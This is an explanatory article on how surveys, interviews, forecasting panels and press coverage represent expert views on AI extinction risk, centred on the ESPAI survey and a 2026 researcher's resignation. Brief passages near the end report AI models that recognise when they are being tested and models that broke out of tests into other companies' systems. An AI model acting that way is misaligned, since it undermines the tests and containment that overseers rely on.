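# How interviews and surveys represent expert opinion on AI risk

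## The ways expert opinion on AI risk is collected

Politicians, journalists and campaigners often cite experts when they argue about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. The expert opinions they cite come from conversations with reporters, interviews by academics, questionnaires sent to thousands of researchers, panels of forecasters, and open letters. The results can sound very different even when everyone has reported them accurately.

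*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers. Assuming that machines one day outperform people at every task, 58% put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% or more. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London study, found that about 3% of roughly 3,700 researchers named existential risk as what worried them most about AI. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote that those who develop AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced his post.

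All three claims can be accurate. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about fake news, which is already here, and she would count towards the 58% and not the 3%. Coxon was describing colleagues at the companies where he had worked, not published authors in general, and "could" fits any probability a person takes seriously. Readers can't interpret each claim without knowing who spoke and what question, if any, they were answering.

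Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Including loss of power matters because some people think extinction is unlikely but a lasting loss of control is much less so. Researchers often summarize their view as a single number called P(doom), their probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe. They frequently give this number without a date or an exact definition. One person's 10% may refer to extinction within ten years, while another's may refer to any permanent loss of control at any time. The first person is far more alarmed, but both views would appear as 10% in a headline.

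### Five sources of claims

In interview-based journalism, which includes books and films as well as news stories, the reporter chooses the people and the questions, can change the questions during the interview, and publishes the parts that serve the story. Readers rarely learn how many people the reporter approached. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) is about the survey behind the 58% figure. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told the reporter that he read the questions and declined to take part because many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also didn't respond, but because she generally ignores e-mails from strangers asking her to do more work. The article gives reasons that a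 table of survey results would leave out, but it doesn't show how many other people stayed away because they shared Dietterich's objection.

In a research interview, the interviewer works from a set list of topics, analyses the answers by a stated method and usually counts everyone who took part. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They found seven of the 25 by searching the literature, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and the recommendations of earlier participants. The participants stayed anonymous and could review their quotes before publication. The paper includes the interview questions, tallies of the answers and the reasons people gave. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of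 AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. That 80% share can't be generalised to all AI researchers, because the literature search used terms such as "intelligence explosion" and so found people who had already written on the idea, for or against.

In a survey, researchers decide beforehand which population they want to describe, write the questions, and publish statistics such as percentages and averages. The 58% figure comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, the team wrote to every author it could reach from six leading AI conferences and journals, around 20,000 people. Respondents to such surveys mostly choose from the answers on offer or fill in a number, so they have little room to say that a question rests on a mistake. O'Donovan and colleagues avoided this in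 their question about the greatest worry by providing a blank text box. They then had to sort the replies into categories by hand, so they used their own judgement to set the categories after people had answered rather than before.

In a forecasting panel, the organisers repeatedly ask the same group of people for probabilities, usually with written reasons. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in the summer of 2025, puts questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The organisers choose the questions and publish summaries of the forecasts and the reasoning. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.7 million words of panelists' explanations. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their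 AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes the panel's eighth round, in which panelists returned to a first-round question about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeating a question helps to show whether the group has changed its mind. In the same round, panelists forecast near-term progress on a benchmark that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. The organisers can check that kind of forecast within a year or two, but nobody could score a forecast of human extinction that came true.

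With a signed statement, an organiser writes the text and experts choose whether to sign it. The best-known example is a single sentence published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the hundreds of signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The public can see the full wording and the names, which is more than most newspaper interviews offer. But the sentence contains no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% can sign it equally sincerely. The list of names also doesn't show how many people saw the text and refused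 to sign. By contrast, when the pollster YouGov later put the identical sentence to US voters, it could report that 70% agreed because it knew it had asked 1,001 people.

### Terms for reading the numbers

The sampling frame is the list from which a team chooses people to ask. O'Donovan and colleagues found no ready-made list of AI researchers, so they built one from researchers with AI papers on a preprint repository. AI Impacts used conference and journal authors. Neither list includes engineers at AI companies who never publish, even if they know a lot about their company's next model.

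The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. It was 15% for ESPAI in 2023 and about 14% for the interviews by Field and colleagues. Low rates worry readers because of non-response bias, the error that arises when those who answer hold different views from those who do not. But a low rate does not by itself cause this bias. Suppose a team invites 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 are worried about extinction and 800 are not. If 30% of the worried researchers and 10% of the others answer, the team receives 60 worried replies and 80 unworried ones. The response rate is 14%, and the survey puts the worried share at 43% instead of the true 20%. If both groups had answered at a rate of 14%, the survey would have found the correct share.

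A low response rate leaves room for bias but doesn't prove that there is any. Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller set a stricter standard in an early survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, which they ran in 2012 and 2013. In their letter to the hundred most cited people in the field, they warned that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion". This makes sense as encouragement to reply, but as a general rule it would disqualify almost every survey of AI researchers and most research interviews with them.

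A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is worded rather than what it asks about. For example, researchers can ask in which year an event will reach a 50% chance, or how likely it is to happen within 20 years. A perfectly consistent person would give compatible answers to both. Grace and colleagues gave each version to a random half of their respondents, and the two sets of answers were inconsistent. The gap between the 58% and the 3% is not a framing effect, because one team asked for a probability and the other asked about respondents' greatest worry.

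A few high answers can raise a survey's mean without changing its median. If three researchers put the risk at 1%, 5% and 30%, the median (the middle answer) is 5% and the mean (the sum divided by the number of people) is 12%. If the highest answer were 90% instead of 30%, the mean would be 32% and the median would still be 5%. In ESPAI's 2023 figures for extremely bad outcomes, the median was 5% and the mean was 9%, because some respondents gave much higher numbers than the rest. A median of 5% also doesn't mean that researchers agree on 5%. In the example, only one of the three gave that answer.

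### Who counts as an expert

Whichever method they use, people collecting expert opinion first have to decide who counts as an expert, and the field has no agreed definition. Newspapers and pollsters tend to use the word loosely. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) points out that the "AI experts" in a Pew Research Center survey were about 1,000 US residents who had written AI publications.

People who publish machine learning papers know how the systems work and have watched earlier progress up close. But Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical forces that shape the technology. Only about 10% of respondents described the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest. Mitchell complained to Scientific American that the survey left out the main conferences on AI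 and ethics, whose authors study harm from AI for a living.

Staff at AI companies see unreleased models and internal plans that outsiders do not. They also have salaries, shares and reputations at stake, and O'Donovan and colleagues argue for scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology in which they have a political or financial stake. People's expectations do seem to vary with where they work. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more doubtful that AI would set off explosive growth in its own abilities than researchers at the leading companies were. The difference could come from inside knowledge or from the company atmosphere, and the interviews cannot separate the two.

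Safety researchers, who work on preventing harm from AI, have usually spent the most time on the arguments about catastrophe, and their views are outliers. In the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), participants rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, while academics and engineers both averaged above 3. Deeper study may explain part of the gap, but part of it must reflect who enters the profession, since people who find the arguments silly are unlikely to make a career of them. Selection can work in the opposite direction in ordinary AI research, where people who come to think the work might end humanity have a reason to leave.

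*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) records the objection that many leading safety researchers do not write code and are therefore unqualified to judge AI risk. Writing code surely helps people judge what a present-day model can do, but it is much less clear that it helps them predict how governments will regulate or how rival companies will behave. Policy specialists are better qualified to answer those questions. Superforecasters have a measured record of accuracy, though mostly on questions that resolve within a few years.

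Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on who is asked. In a 2022 forecasting tournament cited by Grace and colleagues, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. The median AI expert gave 3%, and the median specialist in existential risk in general gave 4.75%. The highest of these medians is more than ten times the lowest, so anyone who cites one of them as "the expert estimate" has chosen one group's answer over the others.

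### What experts believe, and whether they are right

Sampling frames, response rates and faithful quotation affect how accurately surveys and interviews report what experts believe. Whether the experts are right is a separate question. A flawless questionnaire answered by every AI researcher in the world would show what those researchers believe, but it would leave the danger itself about as uncertain as before.

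Dietterich told Scientific American that he doubts most survey respondents carry out a careful risk analysis before they answer. He may well be right, and that is a good reason not to treat their numbers as forecasts, but it is not evidence that they hold some other view than the one they gave. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), a defence of ESPAI by the researcher who leads it, concedes that the guesses are probably not a reliable forecast. She argues that they are worth collecting because people had often assumed that nobody working in AI worried about existential risk, and the answers show that this is false.

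A few interviews would have served that limited purpose equally well, because one worried researcher is enough to refute the claim that nobody is worried. Showing that the worry is common requires surveying a well-chosen group. But even a large multiple-choice survey doesn't record why people are worried, which a reporter or academic interviewer can ask them.

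## Whom journalists and authors interview, and which words they keep

Reporters can ask experts why they do or don't fear AI, but what readers learn depends on whom the reporter calls, who agrees to talk, which of their sentences go into the story and what headline the editor chooses. The coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation is a useful case because many outlets worked from the same public posts, which anyone can compare with the stories.

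Coxon, who was 27, announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He had spent about three years in AI research, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Within two hours Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right about what AI developers believe. (Alignment is the problem of making an AI system's behaviour match what people want.) Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Zeteo reproduced Hubinger's post. Coxon's announcement soon passed 150 million views, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *The AI extinction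 warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

### Finding people to quote

Coxon sought out the reporters. More often, a reporter on deadline has to think of someone to call, and the easiest choice is a person who gave a good quote last time. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* draws on interviews with British technology journalists about how they choose sources. One described finding "somebody who has got a plausible manner and speaks well" and then staying with that person for perhaps too long. A tabloid reporter admitted to reworking quotes that other outlets had published. One conversation with one expert can therefore appear in several articles, and readers may mistake it for agreement among several experts.

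For the same study, the researchers listed the 150 most cited academic AI specialists in the UK and the 150 most cited in the US, then counted how often each name appeared in 114 major news outlets up to September 2019. Ten people received 77% of the British group's mentions, and another ten received 70% of the American group's. More than half of the 300 never appeared. Being highly cited by other scientists didn't predict appearing in the news, but having ties to a company did. The 49 academics with such ties made up 16% of the list and received 65% of the mentions. This may be because company press offices send journalists a steady supply of stories. But companies also hire academics who are already famous, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

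Other studies count all the sources in news coverage, not just academics. The best known, now mostly of historical interest, is *An Industry-Led Debate*, in which Brennen and Nielsen examined eight months of reporting in six British outlets in 2018. About 33% of the sources came from industry and 17% from universities. According to the Reuters Institute's later review, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, nearly 60% of the articles in that study centred on a company's products, initiatives or announcements.

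A more recent study, Barakat's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), found a heavier tilt. In New York Times stories from January to March 2024, 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. Barakat doesn't report how many articles she read, so it's hard to judge how much a few big company stories could have moved the figure. She also noticed that reporters called people from the industry "AI experts" but called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, an "outside expert".

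The largest sample is from France. In *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground*, Tsimpoukis collected 13,795 articles published in nine national newspapers between 2012 and mid-2022, and used software to identify the people and organisations that journalists named most. From 2016 to 2019, these were big technology companies, French and European politicians and institutions, carmakers, and defence and aerospace firms. The method counts names rather than quotations, so an article about a new phone adds to Apple's total even if nobody at Apple spoke to the reporter. Tsimpoukis also found that risk became a distinct theme only in 2015, after Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and other celebrities signed an open letter about autonomous weapons, although academics had been writing about risk for years.

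Fame also affects which experts the public hears from. *Four biases that leave under represented groups out of genai assisted journalism* reports that English-language media in 2023 quoted five men (Musk, Sam Altman, Geoffrey Hinton, Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman) eight times as often as all 42 women on TIME magazine's list of influential people in AI. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because four of the five were running technology companies and reporters quote executives whenever their companies make news. But those quotes also make the executives familiar, so they become easy choices when reporters need someone to interview about extinction.

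None of these studies recorded what the sources thought about existential risk. A preference for industry voices could make coverage calmer, if company staff play down the dangers of their products. It could also make coverage more alarming, since some company employees, such as Hubinger, warn about AI risk.

Newsrooms can track whom they quote. One British technology journalist told the Reuters Institute that their outlet had begun to record the gender of its sources, because reporters "always end up going back to certain people". Columbia Journalism School's *Toward AI-Powered Source Audits* (2025) describes a tool that the school's Unheard project is building to detect quotations automatically, so that news organisations can audit their sources. An outlet could keep similar records to check how many of the AI risk experts it quotes work for AI companies or safety organisations.

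Science media centres help journalists who are short of time by collecting comments from researchers and publishing them for any journalist to use. A week after Coxon's thread, New Zealand's centre released Tribe's *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (2026), which included full answers from Andrew Lensen, a lecturer in AI at Victoria University of Wellington. A reporter with only an hour could quote a named academic who doesn't work for any of the companies involved. But the centre picks both the experts and the questions, and many outlets may then run the same few comments. Lensen answered questions about whether a global slowdown was achievable, how New Zealand compared with other countries and what people should focus on, but none about how likely he thought extinction was.

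### Getting insiders to talk

Sources also choose which reporters to talk to. The Associated Press story carried by MPR News as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Coxon didn't respond to messages, and that Anthropic and OpenAI hadn't responded by publication. On the same day, TIME published an interview with him, Booth's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), and by that night he was on CNN. Readers of different outlets therefore learned different amounts about his views, for reasons that had little to do with the quality of the reporting.

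Contracts can prevent people from speaking to journalists at all. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the story came out. Many companies also expect reporters to go through the press office, which has a milder effect. When Anna Wang of Anthropic wrote that Coxon's view was common among her peers, she said she was writing in a personal capacity. Those who speak freely are likely to be former employees, people senior enough to get away with it, or people who insist on anonymity. Unhappy people are probably overrepresented among former employees.

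Reporters can make up for some of this by finding several sources who don't depend on each other, asking for documents and telling readers what each source stands to gain. Madison Mills of Axios did the last of these well in *Scoop* (2026), which gave readers two facts they needed to judge Coxon's motives. She reported that he had resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer profited from talking up that company, and that he still held equity in OpenAI.

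### Choosing the words

An interview can narrow a claim that looked sweeping on social media. In his thread, Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners later. The two statements are compatible, because a person can think the race itself is irresponsible. But someone who had read only the thread could easily think Coxon had watched colleagues skip safety checks.

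Coxon's warnings also varied in strength. In the thread, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told the BBC that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future", a remark that TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reproduced. A journalist can quote either sentence accurately, but the choice affects how extreme Coxon appears.

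Paraphrase allows much larger changes. The Associated Press changed Coxon's "the people building AI" to "some working on AI development", and his "kill us all" to "threaten human life". The first change is defensible. Marcus (2026) judged in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that Coxon could testify to thinking that was common at the two companies but "presumably not universal". The second change loses Coxon's point about the scale of the threat, because "threaten human life" could also describe a danger to a few people, such as faulty brakes.

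Elsewhere, the paraphrase overstated the claim. The summary above Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) said that inside the labs "some experts privately fear a double-digit risk" of extinction within a decade. The widely discussed figure came from one person, Hubinger, who had published it under his own name.

Coverage of Hubinger's post also shows how a cut can change the tone of an opinion without changing the number. In the summary of *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Stanciuc kept only "no plan yet" from Hubinger's remarks on Anthropic. The summary left out Hubinger's belief that the company was trying its best and the fact that the missing plan was for superintelligence, not today's models. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026) had a more frightening headline but kept "trying its best" in its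 first sentence.

A headline can also subtly change the kind of catastrophe an expert warned about. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who has held a senior post at the US government's AI standards centre, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The headline presented this warning about loss of control as one about extinction.

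The simplest protection against a misleading summary is to print the expert's words in full next to it. Zeteo's article did this, so readers can check its sarcastic comments against the original posts.

### Writing the headline

Many more people see headlines than read the articles beneath them, and reporters often don't write their own headlines. MPR News gave its Associated Press story a sober title about a researcher resigning with a warning. Fortune titled an Associated Press report about Coxon *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) and promised readers "what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab", although Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months.

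Labels had a similar effect. Coxon told Mills that "the word doom is kind of silly", but The Information titled its piece *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*. Mills's headline called him a whistleblower, a word that usually means someone who has exposed hidden wrongdoing. TechRadar called him one of Anthropic's "leading researchers". Marcus had seen people dismiss Coxon as an entry-level employee, which Marcus called absurd given Coxon's two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Coxon was neither a leading researcher nor a beginner, but how much weight readers give his warning depends partly on which they think he is.

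Editors also prefer a vivid comparison to a dull one. For *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), CBS News chose a summary line in which Coxon compared AI development to the film *Terminator*. Coxon did make the comparison, but a reader who sees only that line learns nothing about his argument and may conclude that he got the idea from films.

Constantin's article had two headlines that would give readers quite different ideas of what experts think. In one, the warning was splitting Silicon Valley, which suggests a quarrel within the technology industry. In the other, AI researchers backed the warning while the Pentagon rejected it, which suggests a quarrel between scientists and the government.

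### Lists of alarmed experts, and the search for other voices

Within two days of the thread, Zeteo published a list of nine AI researchers and executives under a headline about experts warning that AI could "kill us all very soon". The list is good evidence that Coxon wasn't alone. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. But the editors chose people who were alarmed, so the list would look the same whether 5% or 95% of staff agreed with Coxon. The list also included people who didn't quite fit the headline. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know his probability of "literal extinction", though he called the pace of development terrifying and thought humanity would need luck to avoid the various bad outcomes.

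Repetition makes a small group look larger. Hubinger's estimate appears in Zeteo, Constantin, Stanciuc, Marcus, Tom's Hardware and Scientific American, so someone who read all six would have seen one man's estimate six times. Employees who thought the danger was exaggerated also had less reason to post, since they would gain little by starting a public argument, while supporting a colleague's widely shared thread wins praise.

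Reporters look for disagreement partly to be fair and partly because conflict makes a better story. Research on climate coverage shows how this can mislead readers. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff sampled 636 articles on global warming that four leading US newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explain it. Climate scientists were far from evenly divided, so these articles looked fair but gave readers a wrong idea of the science, a problem called false balance.

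AI risk is different because experts have no settled view that balanced coverage could misrepresent. If a reporter pairs someone who expects extinction with someone who thinks the idea is ridiculous, each may represent a real group, but the pairing leaves out people near ESPAI's median of 5%, who think catastrophe is unlikely and may still find it worth worrying about. Lensen made much the same complaint about "two polarised views", one that AI will make people extinct and the other that it is all hype. Adding an interview with someone in the middle would fix this better than cutting either of the other two.

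Even when reporters interview a wider range of people, the new interviewees may be answering a different question. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, quoted people from two cybersecurity companies. Artem Dinaburg of Trail of Bits said that recent incidents, in which AI models had broken into real computer systems during tests, were generally security incidents, and that better security practice might be the most attainable place to start. He declined to predict the future and conceded that alignment looked harder than his own work. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne warned that a large enough collective of AI agents would eventually find a way past defences. Neither said whether Hubinger's 10% was too high. TechRadar's "experts" on whether countries could agree to slow AI down included the owner of a security firm and a vice-president at a software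 company, whose job titles don't indicate expertise in arms control.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, disagreed with Coxon directly. He accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were reporting honestly on the mood inside their companies, but argued that technical staff have no special knowledge of how wars work or how the wider world would respond. He also argued that nobody had explained convincingly how a superintelligent machine would go from wanting power to killing every human. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, objected instead that Coxon failed to tell people what to do about the danger. Marcus's criticism is more relevant to whether the warning is true, because a person can be right about a danger without knowing how to stop it.

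Some outlets were cautious in few words. The Scripps report *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026), by Brown, has that caution in its title. "Some researchers" is vague but accurate, and readers are unlikely to mistake it for an estimate of how many researchers agree.

### Three books and their interviews

Authors have more time than reporters and can explain how they worked. James Barrat, a documentary film-maker, wrote *Our Final Invention* (2013) to warn that AI could drive humanity extinct. He interviewed people who were building AI and people who were studying its dangers, and used the conversations to support his argument. He chose interviewees who could help him explain the danger, which is fair for an author making a case. The book shows that some informed people took the risk of extinction seriously in 2013, but it doesn't report how many interviewees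 agreed, so it can't show how common the worry was.

For *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Martin Ford interviewed 23 prominent researchers and entrepreneurs, most of them for at least an hour, and printed the conversations as questions and answers. He put some of the same questions to nearly everyone, including one about when human-level AI would arrive, so readers can compare the replies. Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell treat loss of control as a serious problem, while Rodney Brooks and Andrew Ng think the fear is misplaced or far too early. Ford doesn't claim a consensus. His selection leans towards the famous, and he points out that seven of the 23 had worked for Google or its parent company. He also let interviewees revise the edited text, which protects them from misquotation but also lets them soften anything they regret saying.

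Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) draws on by far the most interviews, more than 300 with about 260 people, over 90 of whom were current or former OpenAI staff. Hao also used internal messages and documents. OpenAI did not cooperate. Her claims concern how OpenAI gained power and what it did with it, and she chose people for what they had seen, including workers and communities far from Silicon Valley whom the industry had affected. A random sample of AI researchers would be nearly useless for finding out what happened inside one company. But if Hao had drawn a random sample of 260 researchers and all of them had answered, she could have estimated the share who feared extinction to within about six percentage points. No such margin can be calculated for people chosen for their knowledge of events, however many there are.

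### Whether insiders soften their words

Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, interviews with industry leaders systematically understate how worried they are. Many people suspect instead that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. Lensen advised being "a bit sceptical" for that reason. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, rejected the idea and said that he and his colleagues were simply scared.

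The evidence so far is thin. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher whom Constantin quoted, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. This fits Coxon's account, but it describes what senior people believe, not what they tell reporters. Hubinger is senior and was blunt in public, although he gave his number in reply to Coxon, who had taken the risk of speaking first. Coxon told Mills that serious leaders in the industry were on record as expecting "the potential for human extinction", and the heads of three leading companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. So leaders haven't kept the possibility secret. If they soften anything, it must be how likely they think extinction is or how strongly they feel about it.

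Four days after the thread, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. TechRadar quoted a sentence in which he hopes to reduce "the risk that something goes seriously wrong". Readers can't tell from that sentence alone whether he is politely referring to everybody dying or accurately describing a range of outcomes, most of which people would survive.

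A confidential survey would be a better test. Researchers could ask staff at several companies for their probability of human extinction from AI within ten years, and tell a random half that their answers would appear under their names. If the median among senior staff were 5% with names attached and 15% without, that would support Coxon. If the named answers were higher, the marketing theory would be more plausible. The test would only work if staff trusted the promise of confidentiality, and they might not trust a survey run by their employer.

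Journalists are well placed to carry out another test. They could use messages from leaks or court cases to compare what an executive wrote to colleagues with what the same person told the press in the same month. They would also need the full recording of each interview, because an executive might seem to have softened a warning that an editor cut. Private remarks aren't necessarily more honest than public ones. People exaggerate to friends, and a manager may sound more frightened to a worried team than she is.

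### What interviews can find out

Journalism's strongest advantage is reaching people who may never appear in a survey. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. People who do this work without publishing it fall outside ESPAI's sampling frame. Reporters heard from him and several of his former colleagues within a day of his resignation, whereas large academic surveys take months to plan and analyse.

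Coxon also gave interviewers his reasons. He told Mills that models now know when someone is testing them, which makes the tests less informative. He told CNN that today's models frightened him less than the prospect of AI making itself more intelligent. According to Hall, he told *Wired* that he spoke out partly because of a July incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Together, these remarks form an argument whose parts other people can dispute or defend separately. Someone could accept that models recognise tests, for instance, and still doubt that AI will soon improve itself without human help.

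Reporters can also compare what people say with what they do. Thomas wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of surviving. Coxon had already given up his Anthropic shares, which is much stronger evidence that he means what he says. It isn't evidence that he's right, since people often make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

The same approach works on companies. Hall compared two of Anthropic's explanations. In July, after its models had broken into real systems in three tests, the company attributed the incidents more to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September, after finding a fourth incident, it acknowledged that badly configured tests had made the break-ins possible but put more emphasis on the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness. A reporter who had kept the July statement could ask the company why its explanation had changed.

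## Who answers the large surveys

Unlike a collection of interviews, a survey can show how common a view is, but only if the people who reply think much like the people who don't. In ESPAI, 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, but critics doubt that the figure would be similar among the people who didn't reply.

The 2023 round is still the latest with results. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and said in 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but it doesn't appear to have released them by early December 2026. The ESPAI figures quoted today are therefore three years old and predate all of the current leading models.

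### How the 2023 survey worked

Grace and colleagues started with everyone who published in 2022 at one of six venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, so these venues cover much of the field's most respected work. The team collected about 21,800 names and found e-mail addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 of the addresses did not work, which left 18,459 people who could have received an invitation.

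The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The team kept it vague so that people wouldn't decide whether to reply based on how they felt about AI catastrophes. But Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the e-mails named some of the researchers and their institutions and linked to earlier rounds, so a curious recipient could find out what the survey covered.

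The team then ran an experiment on payment. It offered 5% of the people on its list $50, or a charity donation of the same value, and offered another 5% nothing. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the people it had first offered nothing. The survey took about 16 minutes, so $50 was good pay for a doctoral student, but it may not have tempted many researchers on technology company salaries.

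Most people received an announcement, an invitation and four reminders before the survey closed, nine days after the invitation. At least one question was answered by 2,778 people, or 15% of those with working addresses. That rate is normal for a survey of this kind. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. The University College London survey had a response rate of 4%, according to AI Impacts. The team did well by the standards of its field, but that doesn't mean 15% is enough, because all large surveys of busy scientists may suffer from the same bias.

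To keep the survey short, the team gave each person a random selection of questions. For instance, each respondent estimated when AI would manage each of four tasks from a list of 39, which produced around 250 estimates per task. Everyone received the general question about how good or bad the long-run outcome would be, which produced the 58% figure. Near the end, each person also received one of three versions of a question specifically about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

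### How many people answered the extinction question

The random selection has caused a lot of confusion. In 2022 the survey had 738 respondents, but only 149 answered one version of the extinction question and 162 answered another, because most respondents never saw the question. Readers may wrongly conclude that most skipped it because they thought it was silly. In 2023 the three versions drew 1,321, 661 and 655 answers, which add up to 95% of all respondents.

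Choosing people at random doesn't bias the result, but a small group makes it less precise. The margin of error on a percentage is about eight points either way with 149 answers and less than three with 1,321. The critics of the 2022 figures were right that the figures came from few people, but any who thought the others had refused to answer were wrong.

People who quit a survey partway through can also distort its results. If researchers who think extinction is absurd quit when they reach questions about it, those who remain will look more worried than the field as a whole. AI Impacts replies that 95% of the 2023 respondents reached the end, and that half of them saw questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before any mention of extinction. It also calculates a worst case, in which the 5% who left were the least worried people and the least worried 5% of those who stayed skipped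 the extinction question. Counting both groups would move the median to what is now the 45th percentile, where the answer is still 5%.

Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. They could see at most the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Even if all 492 left in disgust and would have put the risk below 5%, counting them would lower the 58% to about 49%, just short of a majority.

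The complaint is stronger against the 2022 survey, which only 73% of respondents finished. The share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, as one would expect if less worried people had dropped out in 2022 but stayed in 2023. However, the average answer to the main extinction question hardly changed (15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023), which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The 2023 ESPAI figures are the better ones to cite, because the problem barely arises there.

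### Whether worried researchers replied more often

Self-selection can have a very large effect on survey answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes how an audience at Harvard University answered a slightly altered version of ESPAI's main extinction question. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among ESPAI's AI researchers. Some of the gap may be due to the two years of AI progress between the surveys, or to the audience picking from ranges while the researchers typed in a number. But people who go to an event about AI risk are bound to be unusually interested in it.

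ESPAI's respondents also chose to take part, but they knew much less about the survey when they agreed to it. AI Impacts' best evidence that self-selection didn't matter much comes from a question about how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Some answered "very little" or "a little", meaning that the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe was 5%, the same as the whole group's. These respondents are unlikely to have taken part because they were alarmed about AI, since they had hardly thought about the danger.

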